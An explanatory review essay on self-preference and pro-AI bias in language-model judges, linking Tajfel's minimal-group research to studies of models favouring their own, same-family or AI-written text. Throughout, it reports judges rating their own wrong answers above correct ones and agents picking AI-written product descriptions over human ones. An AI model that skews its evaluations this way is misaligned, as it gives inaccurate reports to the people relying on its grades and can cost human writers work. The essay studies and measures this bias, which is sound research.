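# Self-preference and pro-AI bias in language models, and whether they amount to group loyalty against humans

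## What group favouritism is, and what would show it in a machine

Pro-AI bias is a loose name for language models' tendency to favour AI systems or their output over people or people's work. Researchers have reported it in models that grade essays, recommend products and screen job applicants. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), for example, Walter Laurito, Benjamin Davis and colleagues had models choose between product descriptions. The name covers several behaviours, only some of which would amount to favouritism toward AI as a group.

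A model that prefers the machine-written text in a pair may be favouring machines as a group. It may also be responding to the even, orderly style typical of AI assistants, whoever wrote the text. Or the machine-written text may be better. The choice alone doesn't show which explanation is right. The difference matters because a preference for certain phrasing is a measurement error that users can correct for, while loyalty to AI systems at the expense of humans would bear on how powerful AI systems might treat people.

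A language model, or LLM, is an AI system trained first to predict text and then to act as an assistant or agent. An LLM judge is a language model used to score texts or choose between them, usually because human graders are slow and expensive. An agent is a language model that uses software to carry out tasks over many steps, such as searching, comparing offers, sending messages and perhaps paying for something. These tasks involve judgements, so a bias found in an LLM judge can also affect what an agent buys or whom it shortlists.

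### Tajfel's experiments

The idea of group favouritism and the standard way of measuring it both come from social psychology. Henri Tajfel, a psychologist working in Bristol, set out to learn how little it takes for people to favour their own group, and reported in *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (1970) that it takes almost nothing.

According to *Henri Tajfel, experiments*, an unsigned web summary on Age of the Sage, 64 schoolboys aged 14 and 15 took part in Tajfel's first experiment. The boys guessed how many dots had flashed on a screen, and the experimenters then told each boy privately that he was an "overestimator" or an "underestimator". In a second experiment, the boys chose between paintings and were told that they belonged to the "Klee group" or the "Kandinsky group". The experimenters had actually assigned the groups at random. Each boy then divided money between two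 others, whom he knew only by code number and group, and could give none to himself. The groups had never met as groups, had no quarrel, and would stop existing when the session ended. Psychologists call such groups minimal, and *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) applies the same kind of task to AI agents.

The boys divided the money by picking one column from a printed grid, or payoff matrix, in which the top number went to one recipient and the bottom number to the other. Take a matrix of thirteen columns, where the award to a boy's own group rises by one point per column and the award to the other group rises by two:

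| Column | Own group | Other group | Total | Own group's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 8 | +6 |
| 4 | 10 | 7 | 17 | +3 |
| 7 | 13 | 13 | 26 | 0 |
| 10 | 16 | 19 | 35 | −3 |
| 13 | 19 | 25 | 44 | −6 |

Someone who wants equal shares picks column 7, and someone who wants the most for their own group picks column 13, which also gives the largest combined total. Column 1 makes sense only to someone who cares about being ahead, because the own-group recipient gets twelve points fewer than in column 13 but leads by six instead of trailing by six. *The Effect of Trait Self-Awareness, Self-Reflection, and Perceptions of Choice Meaningfulness* names these four strategies parity, maximum in-group profit, maximum joint profit and maximum difference. Other matrices oppose different combinations of the strategies, and researchers use a participant's choices across the matrices to compute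 how strongly each strategy influences them.

In their full 1971 write-up, Tajfel, Billig and Bundy reported that maximising the two groups' joint profit had no significant influence on how the boys divided the money, while maximising their own group's profit had some. The clearest influence was maximising the difference between the groups in favour of their own, even when that meant less money for their own group. This was only a tendency, since fairness also shaped the choices, as Tajfel and Turner acknowledged in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (1979).

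The effect has held up well. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes a 2025 experiment that found favouritism in all 20 countries studied, though its size varied. The paper also describes a meta-analysis in which favouritism grew when experimenters primed loyalty or competition and shrank when they stressed equality.

The cause of this favouritism is less settled. Tajfel and Turner's social identity theory holds that people take part of their self-image from the groups they belong to, and so want those groups to do better than others. *Investigating the Evolution of Ingroup Favoritism Using a Minimal Group Interaction Paradigm* reviews a rival account, in which people favour members of their own group because they expect them to return the favour.

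### Attachment without hostility

Brewer (1999), in *The Psychology of Prejudice*, argued that attachment to one's own group is separate from hostility toward another, and that much of the discrimination between groups comes from attachment rather than hostility. Boys who give up money to keep another group behind may therefore be acting out of attachment to their own group, even if they look malicious. Brewer allowed that many of the more virulent forms of prejudice and racism most likely do come from hostility.

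Brewer's best evidence came from a field study of 30 ethnic groups in East Africa. Almost every group rated itself above all the others on traits such as honesty and trustworthiness, but how highly a group rated itself was essentially uncorrelated with how much distance it wanted from outsiders. Brewer also cited laboratory studies in which people gave their own group extra rewards but were reluctant to harm the other group directly, so favouritism nearly vanished when they had to hand out harms instead. This laboratory evidence is weaker than it looked in 1999. According to Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues, a few later experiments reproduced the difference between rewards and harms, but others did not find it.

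Attachment to one's own group can still harm outsiders. When there is a fixed amount to share, favouring one's own group leaves less for everyone else, even if nobody wishes them ill. Outsiders also get less help and less benefit of the doubt. Attachment can also turn into hostility. Brewer thought this happens most readily when a group feels threatened, when groups compete for resources or power, and when a single division splits a society in two. A division between humans and AI systems would be of that last kind. We cannot tell from studies of schoolboys whether language models have anything like the needs that drive people to defend such divisions.

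### Similarity, familiarity and evidence

Tajfel and Turner defined intergroup behaviour as behaviour based on people identifying themselves and others as members of different social categories. Much unequal treatment doesn't meet this definition because it happens for other reasons, three of which matter a great deal for machines.

One alternative explanation is similarity. The boys in the Klee group supposedly shared a taste in painting, so they may have been favouring people like themselves, regardless of group. In 1973 Tajfel and Billig assigned groups openly at random, and the favouritism persisted. But even a coin flip gives two people something in common. In *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity*, Deschrijver and Ramsey (2025) ran seven preregistered experiments without groups, involving over 1,400 people. Participants made a choice or flipped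 a coin, learned one other person's result, and awarded that person money. They gave 43.1% more when the results matched than when they differed. Ramsey, in *Group bias and discrimination*, cautions that this does not make groups unimportant, and the 1973 experiment had found that random group labels had a stronger effect than similarity without groups. So similarity alone can produce unequal treatment, but how much of Tajfel's original effect it explains is still open. Likewise, a language model acting as a judge may favour another model's essay because it resembles what the judge would have written itself.

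Familiarity is related to similarity but distinct from it. People tend to prefer what they already know, and Brewer counts this preference among the ordinary supports of group feeling. Perplexity is a rough measure of familiarity for a language model, and it is low when the model predicts a text well. A model's own writing has low perplexity for that model, almost by construction, so familiarity and machine authorship usually occur together. The opening of Genesis is an exception, since it is extremely familiar but written by humans, and a model that favoured it could be showing a preference for familiar text but not loyalty to machines.

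The remaining reason is that group membership can be evidence. Economists distinguish two kinds of discrimination here, as *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) sets out. In Gary Becker's model of 1957 the employer has a taste: they would rather not hire from some group, whatever its members can do, and will forgo profit to avoid it. In Edmund Phelps's model of 1972 the employer has no such taste, only poor information. They see an imperfect signal of each worker's ability, such as a test score, and fill in the rest from what they believe about the worker's group. In the simplest version,

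estimate = *w* × signal + (1 − *w*) × group average,

where *w* runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the reliability of the signal. Apply this to an LLM judge marking two solutions to a physics problem that it can only half check. Both look worth 70. The judge's training has left it with the expectation that AI solutions average 80 and human ones 60. With *w* at one half, the solution marked as AI-written gets 75 and the one marked as human gets 65. That is a ten-point gap with no partiality anywhere in it.

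The judge's expectation may be wrong. If AI and human solutions to such problems are equally good on average, the judge is treating the human author unfairly, but because of a false belief. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) showed that researchers who overlook this possibility will mistake false beliefs for a taste. Its review of the empirical economics literature from 1990 to 2018 found that fewer than 7% of papers had considered it. The paper's remedies can be applied to machines with little change. Researchers can vary how much information the judge gets, ask it what it expects of each group, and supply accurate figures to see whether the gap closes. In the formula, *w* is 1 when the signal is fully reliable, so the group average drops out. A gap that remains on problems the judge can check completely is therefore hard to explain as inference.

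### Five tests

These distinctions turn into five questions that one can put to any experiment on pro-AI bias.

1. Quality: does the favour exceed what the quality of the work warrants?
2. Source: does it follow who the judge believes wrote the text, or only the style?
3. Scope: does it extend to AI systems in general, or only to the model itself?
4. Cost: does it appear when humans bear the cost?
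5. Robustness: does it hold across tasks and wordings?

The quality test needs a measure of quality that is independent of the judge. Problems with a known right answer provide a good one. For essays or advertisements, researchers mostly rely on human raters, who have tastes of their own, so a gap between model and human verdicts shows that they disagree but not which is wrong.

The natural tool for the source test is a source label, a statement, true or false, of who or what wrote a text. An evaluator shows the judge one human text and one AI text, each under both labels, which makes four combinations. If the score for the same text changes with the label, the judge is responding to the author's believed identity. If the score changes only with the text, the cause is in the writing. In a blind evaluation, where the judge gets no label, a model might still recognise machine prose and favour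 it for that reason. A preference in a blind test is therefore compatible with group favouritism but is weak evidence for it. A label effect may still be Phelps's kind of discrimination, so the source test needs to be run alongside the quality test.

Tajfel's original design never let a boy pay himself, so that favouring his group could be distinguished from favouring himself. Many experiments on LLM judges lack that safeguard, because the judge's own output is among the options. Self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own output above other output of equal quality, is a problem for anyone who relies on model-written grades, but it isn't enough to show group favouritism. For that, a model from one company should also favour the work of a rival company's model over comparable human work.

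Brewer's distinction is the reason for the cost test, whose results come in degrees. A model might give an AI system more when this takes nothing from anyone, give it more when a person gets less as a result, or leave a person worse off when no AI system gains. Only the last pattern would indicate hostility. It also helps to know how the model treats everybody else. *How Parochialism and Altruism Shape Our Conflict Behavior* (Max Planck Institute, 2025) describes an instrument that Hannes Rusch, Isabel Thielmann and their collaborators built to measure general helpfulness and in-group favouritism separately in people. Without a similar separation, a model that is generous to every recipient would look pro-AI in any experiment where all the recipients were AI systems.

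Critics of the minimal-group experiments suspected from the start that the boys, after hearing so much about groups, concluded that the experimenters wanted them to discriminate. Tajfel and Turner replied that the participants' reports after the sessions revealed no shared idea of how they ought to behave, and that only a tiny minority had some idea of the hypothesis. *Manufacturing Pessimism* renews the worry, objecting that the matrices highlight the contrast between groups while leaving out everything people normally go by, such as merit, need or past dealings. The worry is more serious with language models, because their training text almost certainly includes accounts of Tajfel's experiment and its famous result. A model that reproduces the result may be repeating a pattern from that text. Models also tend to choose an option because of where it appears in the list, which is called position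 bias. An effect that disappears when someone reorders the options or rewrites the instructions is weak evidence of how a model will act elsewhere.

A hypothetical case shows how the tests can disagree about one choice. A small hotel has an AI agent pick a laundry service. Two laundries send quotes with the same price and terms, one written by the laundry's owner and the other by a chatbot. The agent picks the laundry with the chatbot's quote. The hotel's manager reruns the choice a hundred times, and the chatbot's quote wins 80. Three other hoteliers read both quotes and find them equally good, so the agent favours the chatbot's quote more than its quality warrants. The manager then adds a note saying who wrote each quote, and the chatbot's quote wins about 80 times whether the notes are correct or swapped, so the agent's choice doesn't depend on who it is told wrote each quote. Quotes from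 other companies' chatbots do just as well, so this is not self-preference. When the chatbot's quote is listed second instead of first, it wins only 60 times, so position explains some of the effect but leaves much of it unexplained.

On the cost test, the first laundry's owner loses a contract because the agent prefers AI-written text, but the winner is also a person, and no AI system gains anything. Loyalty to machines isn't needed to explain these results. If the agent's choices had followed the notes when the manager swapped them, loyalty would have been a possible explanation, and the next step would have been to check whether the agent took a chatbot's authorship as a sign of a more reliable laundry.

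## Models that rate their own output higher

A model may favour its own essay because that essay is better. To account for this, researchers measure self-preference as how often a judge model picks its own text minus how often that text is better by a trusted standard. The standard can be a panel of people, an answer key, or another model that wrote neither text.

How large a model's self-preference appears depends heavily on how it is measured. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) had eight language models judge pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous chatbots. OpenAI's GPT-4 judged 2,238 pairs in which one reply was its own. The human voters had preferred GPT-4's reply in 1,960 of those pairs (87.6%), and GPT-4 preferred it in 2,012 (89.9%), a gap of 2.3 percentage points. From the same counts, Wataoka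 and colleagues report a bias score of 52 points, which is the difference between how often GPT-4 agreed with the voters when its reply had won (94.5%) and how often it agreed when its reply had lost (42.5%).

The two numbers are compatible. GPT-4 picked its own losing reply 160 times and rejected its own winning reply 108 times, and these mistakes mostly cancel in the overall rate. But GPT-4 lost only 278 times, so it picked its own reply in more than half of its losses. That looks like partiality, although a fair judge that can't always tell which reply is better could produce the same result. If a model usually writes the better reply, its few losses are probably narrow. A judge that can't detect a narrow difference, and instead goes by which model usually wins, will get most of those cases wrong. This would be the kind of discrimination Phelps described, with the judge's own record as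 the group average.

### Splitting a score into parts

When several models grade one another's work, each score has four parts:

score = average + writer effect + judge effect + own-model premium

The writer effect is how much better or worse a model's texts score with judges in general. The judge effect is how high or low a judge scores texts in general. The own-model premium is the extra score a model gives its own text after accounting for the writer and judge effects.

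Suppose that three invented models, A, B and C, each write a set of essays, and each grades all three sets out of 100. The average score from a judge that didn't write the essays is 60. A writes well (+10) and C writes badly (−10). A is also a strict marker (−5) and C a lenient one (+5), while B is average at both. Every model adds 6 points to its own essays. The scores in bold are the ones that models give themselves:

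| Judge | A's essays | B's essays | C's essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (strict) | **71** | 55 | 45 |
| B | 70 | **66** | 50 |
| C (lenient) | 75 | 65 | **61** |

A's score for itself is 60 + 10 − 5 + 6 = 71. A rates itself 21 points higher than it rates the other two on average (top row), and C rates itself 9 points lower (bottom row). A looks heavily biased and C looks biased against itself. Both have the same 6-point premium, but the differences within each row mostly reflect how well the models write.

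Comparing down the columns misleads in the opposite direction. A's essays get 71 from A and an average of 72.5 from the other judges, while C's essays get 61 from C and an average of 47.5 from the others. Now C looks heavily biased, because C is lenient and A is strict. Averaging over the whole table removes both problems. The three bold scores average 66 and the other six average 60, and the 6-point difference is the premium.

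In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of openly downloadable models choose between pairs of answers. Comparing along rows gave results that correlated at 0.95 with the quality of each family's answers, so that comparison measured ability rather than bias. Comparing down the columns is safe in their design because a judge that must choose one of two answers can't be lenient to both.

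Even a correctly calculated own-model premium can't reveal a taste that all the models share but people lack. The other judges in the table determine the writer effect, so a shared taste raises the writer effect of every model that writes to it and doesn't show up as a premium. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) finds this pattern in Laurito and colleagues' data, with no detectable own-model premium. To detect a shared taste, researchers need a standard from outside the table, such as human ratings.

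### The summarisation experiments

Much of the research on why models favour their own text starts from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). The study used 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which come with human-written summaries. GPT-4, its predecessor GPT-3.5 and a small version of Meta's Llama 2 summarised the same articles. Each model saw pairs of summaries, one of them its own, and answered separately which summary was better and which one it had written.

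All three models favoured their own summaries, most strongly over human-written ones. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results, because reversing the order changed GPT-4's preference in 25% of pairs, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%. They had no independent measure of which summaries were better. Their indirect evidence of bias was that when two models judged the same pairs, each tended to favour its own summary, and they can't both be right.

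GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of the two OpenAI models. When GPT-4 was given a single summary, with no other to compare it to, and asked whether it was the author, it nearly always answered no, even for its own.

To test whether recognition causes the preference, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 (trained them further on a small set of examples) to pick out their own summaries. With 500 examples, both models exceeded 90% accuracy. Self-preference rose with recognition along a roughly straight line, even when the models were trained on one news collection and tested on the other. The researchers also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels, and the results fell on the same line. They checked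 whether training had improved the models' writing, which would have justified the stronger preference, but judges slightly preferred the summaries from before the training.

In another test, the researchers told the judge who had written each summary, sometimes truthfully and sometimes with the names swapped. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 reversed their preferences when the names were swapped, favouring the other author's summary because it carried their own name. The swap made no clear difference for either model on CNN/DailyMail, or for Llama 2 on either collection.

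This is suggestive evidence that recognition matters, and Panickssery and colleagues describe it as initial. But the fine-tuning taught the models to answer a two-way question by naming their own summary, and the question about quality has the same form. The training may have strengthened a habit of naming that summary whatever the question. The control tasks can't rule this out, because none of them rewarded a model for choosing its own text.

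### Familiar text

Wataoka and colleagues proposed a simpler cause, that judges favour text that is predictable to them, including their own. They sorted the Chatbot Arena pairs by how much the two replies differed in perplexity and checked how often each judge chose the more predictable one. Four of the six judges they could test this way favoured predictable replies more strongly than the human voters did.

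They then separated pairs that included the judge's own reply from pairs that didn't. For those four judges, a reply with a given perplexity advantage won about equally often whether the judge or another model had written it. If authorship mattered in itself, the judge's own replies should have won more often at the same perplexity advantage.

The explanation has gaps. The researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, so the test leaves out the judge with by far the largest bias. One of the four judges, a chat model called oasst-pythia-12b, also fits the explanation poorly. It favoured predictable text more than people did, and its own replies were more predictable to it than other models' replies. Yet its self-preference was slightly negative, so something else must have outweighed familiarity.

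GPT-4's disagreements with the voters were often about style. In one example, a user asks for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 simply lists some, while GPT-4 first explains that, as a language model, it can't see the objects around the user. The voters preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own reply. Companies train such habits into their assistants, so a judge with the same training may rate them as strengths. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which measures self-preference against the verdicts of three other models, finds that both the style of the answers and the data used in a judge's later training influence the bias. Żatuchin reports that, in that study, rewriting both answers in one style reduces the bias by a third to a half.

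### Better answers and uncertain judges

Problems with known answers allow a direct test of whether models favour their own answers because those answers are right. Chen, Wei and colleagues ran this test in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), using competition mathematics, factual multiple-choice questions, and programming tasks with automatic checks. Eleven models acted as judges, and each compared its own answers with those of the same seven other models without being told which model had written which answer. Models that were better at the tasks favoured themselves more and judged more accurately.

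Most of this self-preference was justified. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, when Qwen2.5-72B, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba, chose its own answer, it was right 96.6% of the time. The figure for one of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama models was 95.2%.

These percentages offer limited reassurance, because a strong model that always chose itself would score nearly as well. Cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right are more informative. In those cases, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. Chen and colleagues call this harmful self-preference. Stronger models generally showed it at higher rates in such cases, although they made fewer errors overall.

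A judge that prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one may not be doing so because the answer is its own. Having got the problem wrong, it may be unable to recognize the right answer, and would accept the same error in anyone's work. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same problem, while keeping the correct answer the same. They count as self-preference only the extra support the judge gives its own wrong answer over the other model's.

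In their rerun, Roytburg and colleagues averaged the judge's vote probabilities instead of counting verdicts. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 54% chance of being the better one and other models' wrong answers about 34%, which leaves 20 points as self-preference. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers a 33% chance, 5 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers.

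Accounts of how much self-preference survived this correction differ because the paper reports two figures and its abstract conflates them. On average, judge uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, leaving 10.4%. About half of the tests stayed statistically significant after the correction, which is possible because an effect can lose most of its size and still be distinguishable from zero. Żatuchin's statement that about half of the reported cases survive refers to the number of tests.

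The 89.6% reduction is also less dramatic than it sounds. It applies to the chance that a judge picks its own inferior answer, which would be 50% for an unbiased judge that flipped a coin, so most of that chance should never have counted as self-preference. Judges also differed widely around the average. Llama-3.3-70B kept a self-preference of 23 points on factual questions, and Google's Gemma-2-9B kept 23 points on general instructions, while several other judges ended up below zero.

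Roytburg and colleagues also reran the summarisation experiments, using the newer GPT-5 to judge which summaries were better. When their own summary was the worse one, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 picked it 18 to 23 points less often than they picked another model's losing summary. This seems to reverse the original finding, but the comparison is weaker here than in mathematics. The losing summaries compared with GPT-4's came from later models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Llama 3.1, and were matched only on having lost to the same competitor. They may have lost more narrowly, in which case GPT-4 was right to choose them more often.

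If self-preference comes mainly from uncertainty, having judges reason before they give a verdict should reduce it. Chen and colleagues found that harmful self-preference did fall when judges wrote out their reasoning first. Roytburg and colleagues, who corrected for uncertainty, got inconsistent results. With reasoning, corrected self-preference fell from 10 points to −5 for Qwen2.5-7B on factual questions, but rose from −3 to 18 for Qwen2.5-14B in mathematics. Longer reasoning may help a judge find its mistake, or may just repeat the steps that led to it.

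### Judges that mark themselves down

If self-preference were a general feature of language models, most judges would show it when the texts are equally good. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested twenty models on answers to 100 everyday requests. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their scores were within a quarter of a point. They showed each judge the answers in both orders and counted how often it chose its own answer over an equal one both times. They then subtracted how often the same judge chose a given answer both times when neither answer was its own.

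| Judge | Chose own answer | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight of the twenty judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured the others' answers, and three were close to neutral. The average self-preference across all twenty was under 2 points. Seven judges failed to reach 80% accuracy when one answer was clearly better, and four of those were close to guessing. Of the thirteen that reached 80%, six clearly favoured themselves, four clearly favoured others, and three were within 5 points of neutral.

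Yang and colleagues' baseline corrects for inconsistency, because a judge that follows the order of the options rarely chooses the same answer twice. It doesn't remove a judge's general taste for certain styles, although they intend it to. Every outside answer in the baseline has an equal chance of being the one they count, so a taste for one style raises the rate for some answers and lowers it for others. A positive difference may therefore mean only that the judge likes its own style more than GPT-5 and Gemini do. Those two models also decided which answers were equal. Human experts sorted a sample of deliberately difficult cases and agreed with the automatic classification in about 80% of pairs.

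Yang and colleagues also had four of the self-favouring judges compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority deciding the winner. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. The result fits the idea that part of self-preference is a halo effect, in which a style the judge likes raises its opinion of an answer's other qualities.

Human ratings give a similarly mixed picture. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected 5,364 answers from nine models, had three trained people rate each one, and had the same nine models act as judges. Leaving out small adjustments for the quality on which the answer was rated, their model of a judge's score is

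judge's score = constant for that judge + slope × human score + self term + family term

The slope measures how closely the judge follows the human raters. Suppose the slope is 0.8, the self term is 0.25 and the constant is zero. If people rate two answers at 0.5, the judge gives 0.65 to its own and 0.40 to an unrelated model's. The family term is added in the same way to the scores of answers from related models.

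The self term was positive for the GPT models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, close to zero for two older Claude models, and negative for Llama 3 8B. The positive results need some caution because the human scores may have missed real differences in quality. The raters usually gave the same high marks, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was low, at 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The self term includes any quality differences the human scores miss, so it can make the best writers look biased, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the strongest models in the group.

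The company that made a model doesn't predict the direction of its bias. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a positive bias in one study and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a strongly negative one in the other, though the methods differ too much to show that anything changed between the two models. The two DeepSeek models in the table are a cleaner comparison because they were given the same test, and one had almost no bias while the other had a lot. Even the newest of these judges date from late 2025, so the direction of any current model's bias needs to be measured again.

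After these controls, some judges still favor their own output on some tasks, sometimes by more than 20 points. Many other judges show no preference or a preference against their own output. Żatuchin also cites a test by Guey and Bougault in which a program checked whether answers had followed their instructions. The test found no self-preference in four mid-range model families, although it could have missed effects smaller than 13 points.

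### Favour within model families

Bias toward related models is more consistent. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share much of their design and training data, such as Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. Awuni and colleagues tested Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 with 9,312 judgements, and no judge scored its own text. The correct comparison is between the support a family's answers get from the related judge and the support they get from the other three. All four families got more from the related judge, by 3.4 points for Llama, 7.6 for Qwen and Yi, and 8.4 for Gemma. The misleading row comparison showed a 16-point bias toward its own family for Qwen's judge and none for Yi's.

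Differences in quality don't seem to explain the family effect. It stayed essentially unchanged when the researchers added blind human verdicts, which they had for some of the pairs, to the analysis. But the two annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the items, so small differences in quality could have gone undetected. Removing Qwen from the panel of judges lowers the average effect from 6.7 points to 3.7.

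The order of the answers influenced the result more than family did. Swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. Awuni and colleagues counted those pairs as ties, which keeps position bias from being mistaken for family bias but also discards any family bias in them. The true family bias could therefore be larger than reported.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues report that the models that favoured their own output, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also favoured output from other models in their family. Philipp and colleagues, whose work Żatuchin summarises, used physicians as the standard for answers to clinical questions and found a family bias of 6.6 points among GPT models and 11.5 among Gemma models.

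Familiarity statistically accounts for much of the family effect. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to each judge. Answers from the judge's own family had a typical perplexity of about 2, against about 4 for the others (lower means more predictable). When they controlled for predictability, the family effect shrank by 61% but remained statistically significant. They don't claim that familiarity causes 61% of the bias, because a shared cause, such as similar training data, could make an answer both more predictable and more appealing to the judge.

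A judge with family bias favours other models from its product line as well as itself. If this is group loyalty, it is loyalty to that product line, not the general favour toward AI that the scope test is meant to detect. Both answers in these comparisons come from AI systems, so a Qwen judge that favours Qwen over Gemma favours one AI system at another's expense.

### Whether a judge has to recognise its own text

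Self-preference would be more worrying if it depended on recognition, because a model that treats text differently after identifying it as its own is closer to acting on an identity. Panickssery and colleagues note that a model could prefer its own writing without recognising it, and they use "self" only to mean that the same model wrote and judged the text.

Several results suggest that models can favour their own output without recognising it. In the family experiments, the judges never saw their own text, yet they favoured text from related models. In the perplexity test, four of the judges treated equally predictable replies alike, whoever had written them. Models are also unreliable at recognising their own text. Panickssery et al. mention an earlier test with short fables in which GPT-4 did worse than chance, and Żatuchin cites two further studies, one by Davidson and colleagues and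 one by Bai and colleagues, in which models did not reliably recognise what they had written.

This evidence doesn't rule out a role for recognition. A judge might mistake a related model's answer for its own, in which case the family effect would be mistaken recognition. Familiarity and recognition may also be stages of one process, if a model identifies its own text by how predictable it is. Swapping the author names on unchanged XSUM summaries altered two models' verdicts, so information about authorship can sometimes be enough to create a preference. But that experiment gave the judges author names, while in a blind evaluation they would have to infer authorship from the text.

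A model might prefer its own text because it recognises it or because it finds it predictable. Separating these explanations would take an experiment that changes one factor and holds the other fixed. Awuni and colleagues suggest varying how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same. Panickssery and colleagues suggest paraphrasing a model's text until the model no longer recognises it, then checking whether the preference persists. Paraphrasing usually makes text less predictable too, so this test would need a paraphrase that the judge finds as predictable as the original but no longer identifies as its own.

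## Models that choose AI-written descriptions over human-written ones

In most of the experiments above, a judge compared one AI system's writing with another's. A bias toward AI would have to appear when the alternative is human writing, and it would matter most when the judge is choosing something other than a text, such as which product to buy. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), tested for this bias in such choices.

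Laurito and colleagues modelled their experiment on studies of employment discrimination. In one of these, researchers sent Swedish employers identical job applications under Swedish-sounding or Arab-sounding names, so any difference in the response had to come from the name. Laurito and colleagues likewise kept the item the same and varied who had described it, but they attached no names or labels, so the prose was the only sign of authorship. Unlike the job applications, two product descriptions by different writers differ in every sentence, and any of those differences could affect the model's choice.

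### Products, papers and films

The study used 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each came with a human-written description, which was the seller's text for products, the abstract for papers and a Wikipedia plot summary for films. Five models wrote their own versions: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B and Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B.

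To write the product descriptions, the models worked from the product's title and a list of features that GPT-4 had extracted from the seller's text. To write the abstracts, they read the rest of each paper. The researchers told them to keep roughly to the length of the human abstract, because otherwise they wrote two or three times as much. For the films, they got only the title and year and had to recall the plot, so the human and AI descriptions could differ in content as well as style.

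The same five models then chose between the texts, and each judged texts written by all five. They had to recommend one of two products, pick one of two papers for a literature review, or recommend one of two films to buy. *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), an early draft of the study, gives the wording of the product question, which told the model that a client wanted a decision and that it must choose even if the products were more or less identical. Every pair appeared twice, once in each order.

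For comparison, 13 research assistants, six for each type of item, faced the same choices without knowing who had written each description. The AI-written descriptions they saw were all by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The table shows how often people and models chose the item with the AI-written description.

| Item | AI writer | People | Models | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | +53 |
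| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | +37 |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | +17 |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | +11 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | +12 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 |

### Why the comparison with people matters

A model that picks the AI-written description may be responding to a real merit, such as clarity. Laurito and colleagues assume that people would notice such merits too. They therefore treat the rate at which people choose AI-written descriptions as an upper limit on what quality can explain, and count only a model's excess over that rate as bias. The comparison also helps separate a bias peculiar to models from "AI charisma", their term for an appeal that AI prose might have for everyone.

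The case against quality as the explanation is strongest for products, where people usually chose the item with the human-written description and models usually chose the one with the AI-written description. Quality could explain this difference only if the AI descriptions had a merit that models detect and people consider a fault. In their draft, Laurito and colleagues allowed that models might be better than humans at shopping, but thought it more likely that AI prose triggers a bias in them.

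The case for pro-AI bias is weaker for papers, and the draft called it inconclusive. People also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, so the models may have been choosing the better ones. An abstract's style is also fair evidence about the paper, because it is a sample of how the paper is written, while a product listing's style is much poorer evidence about the product.

Differences in consistency alone could also produce a gap between people and models that lean the same way. Suppose the AI abstract is slightly better in every pair. If one reader picks the better abstract 60% of the time and another picks it 80% of the time, they will differ by 20 points in how often they choose the AI abstract, even if they have the same standards. This could explain the results for papers and for GPT-4's film summaries, but not for products, where people and models leaned in opposite directions.

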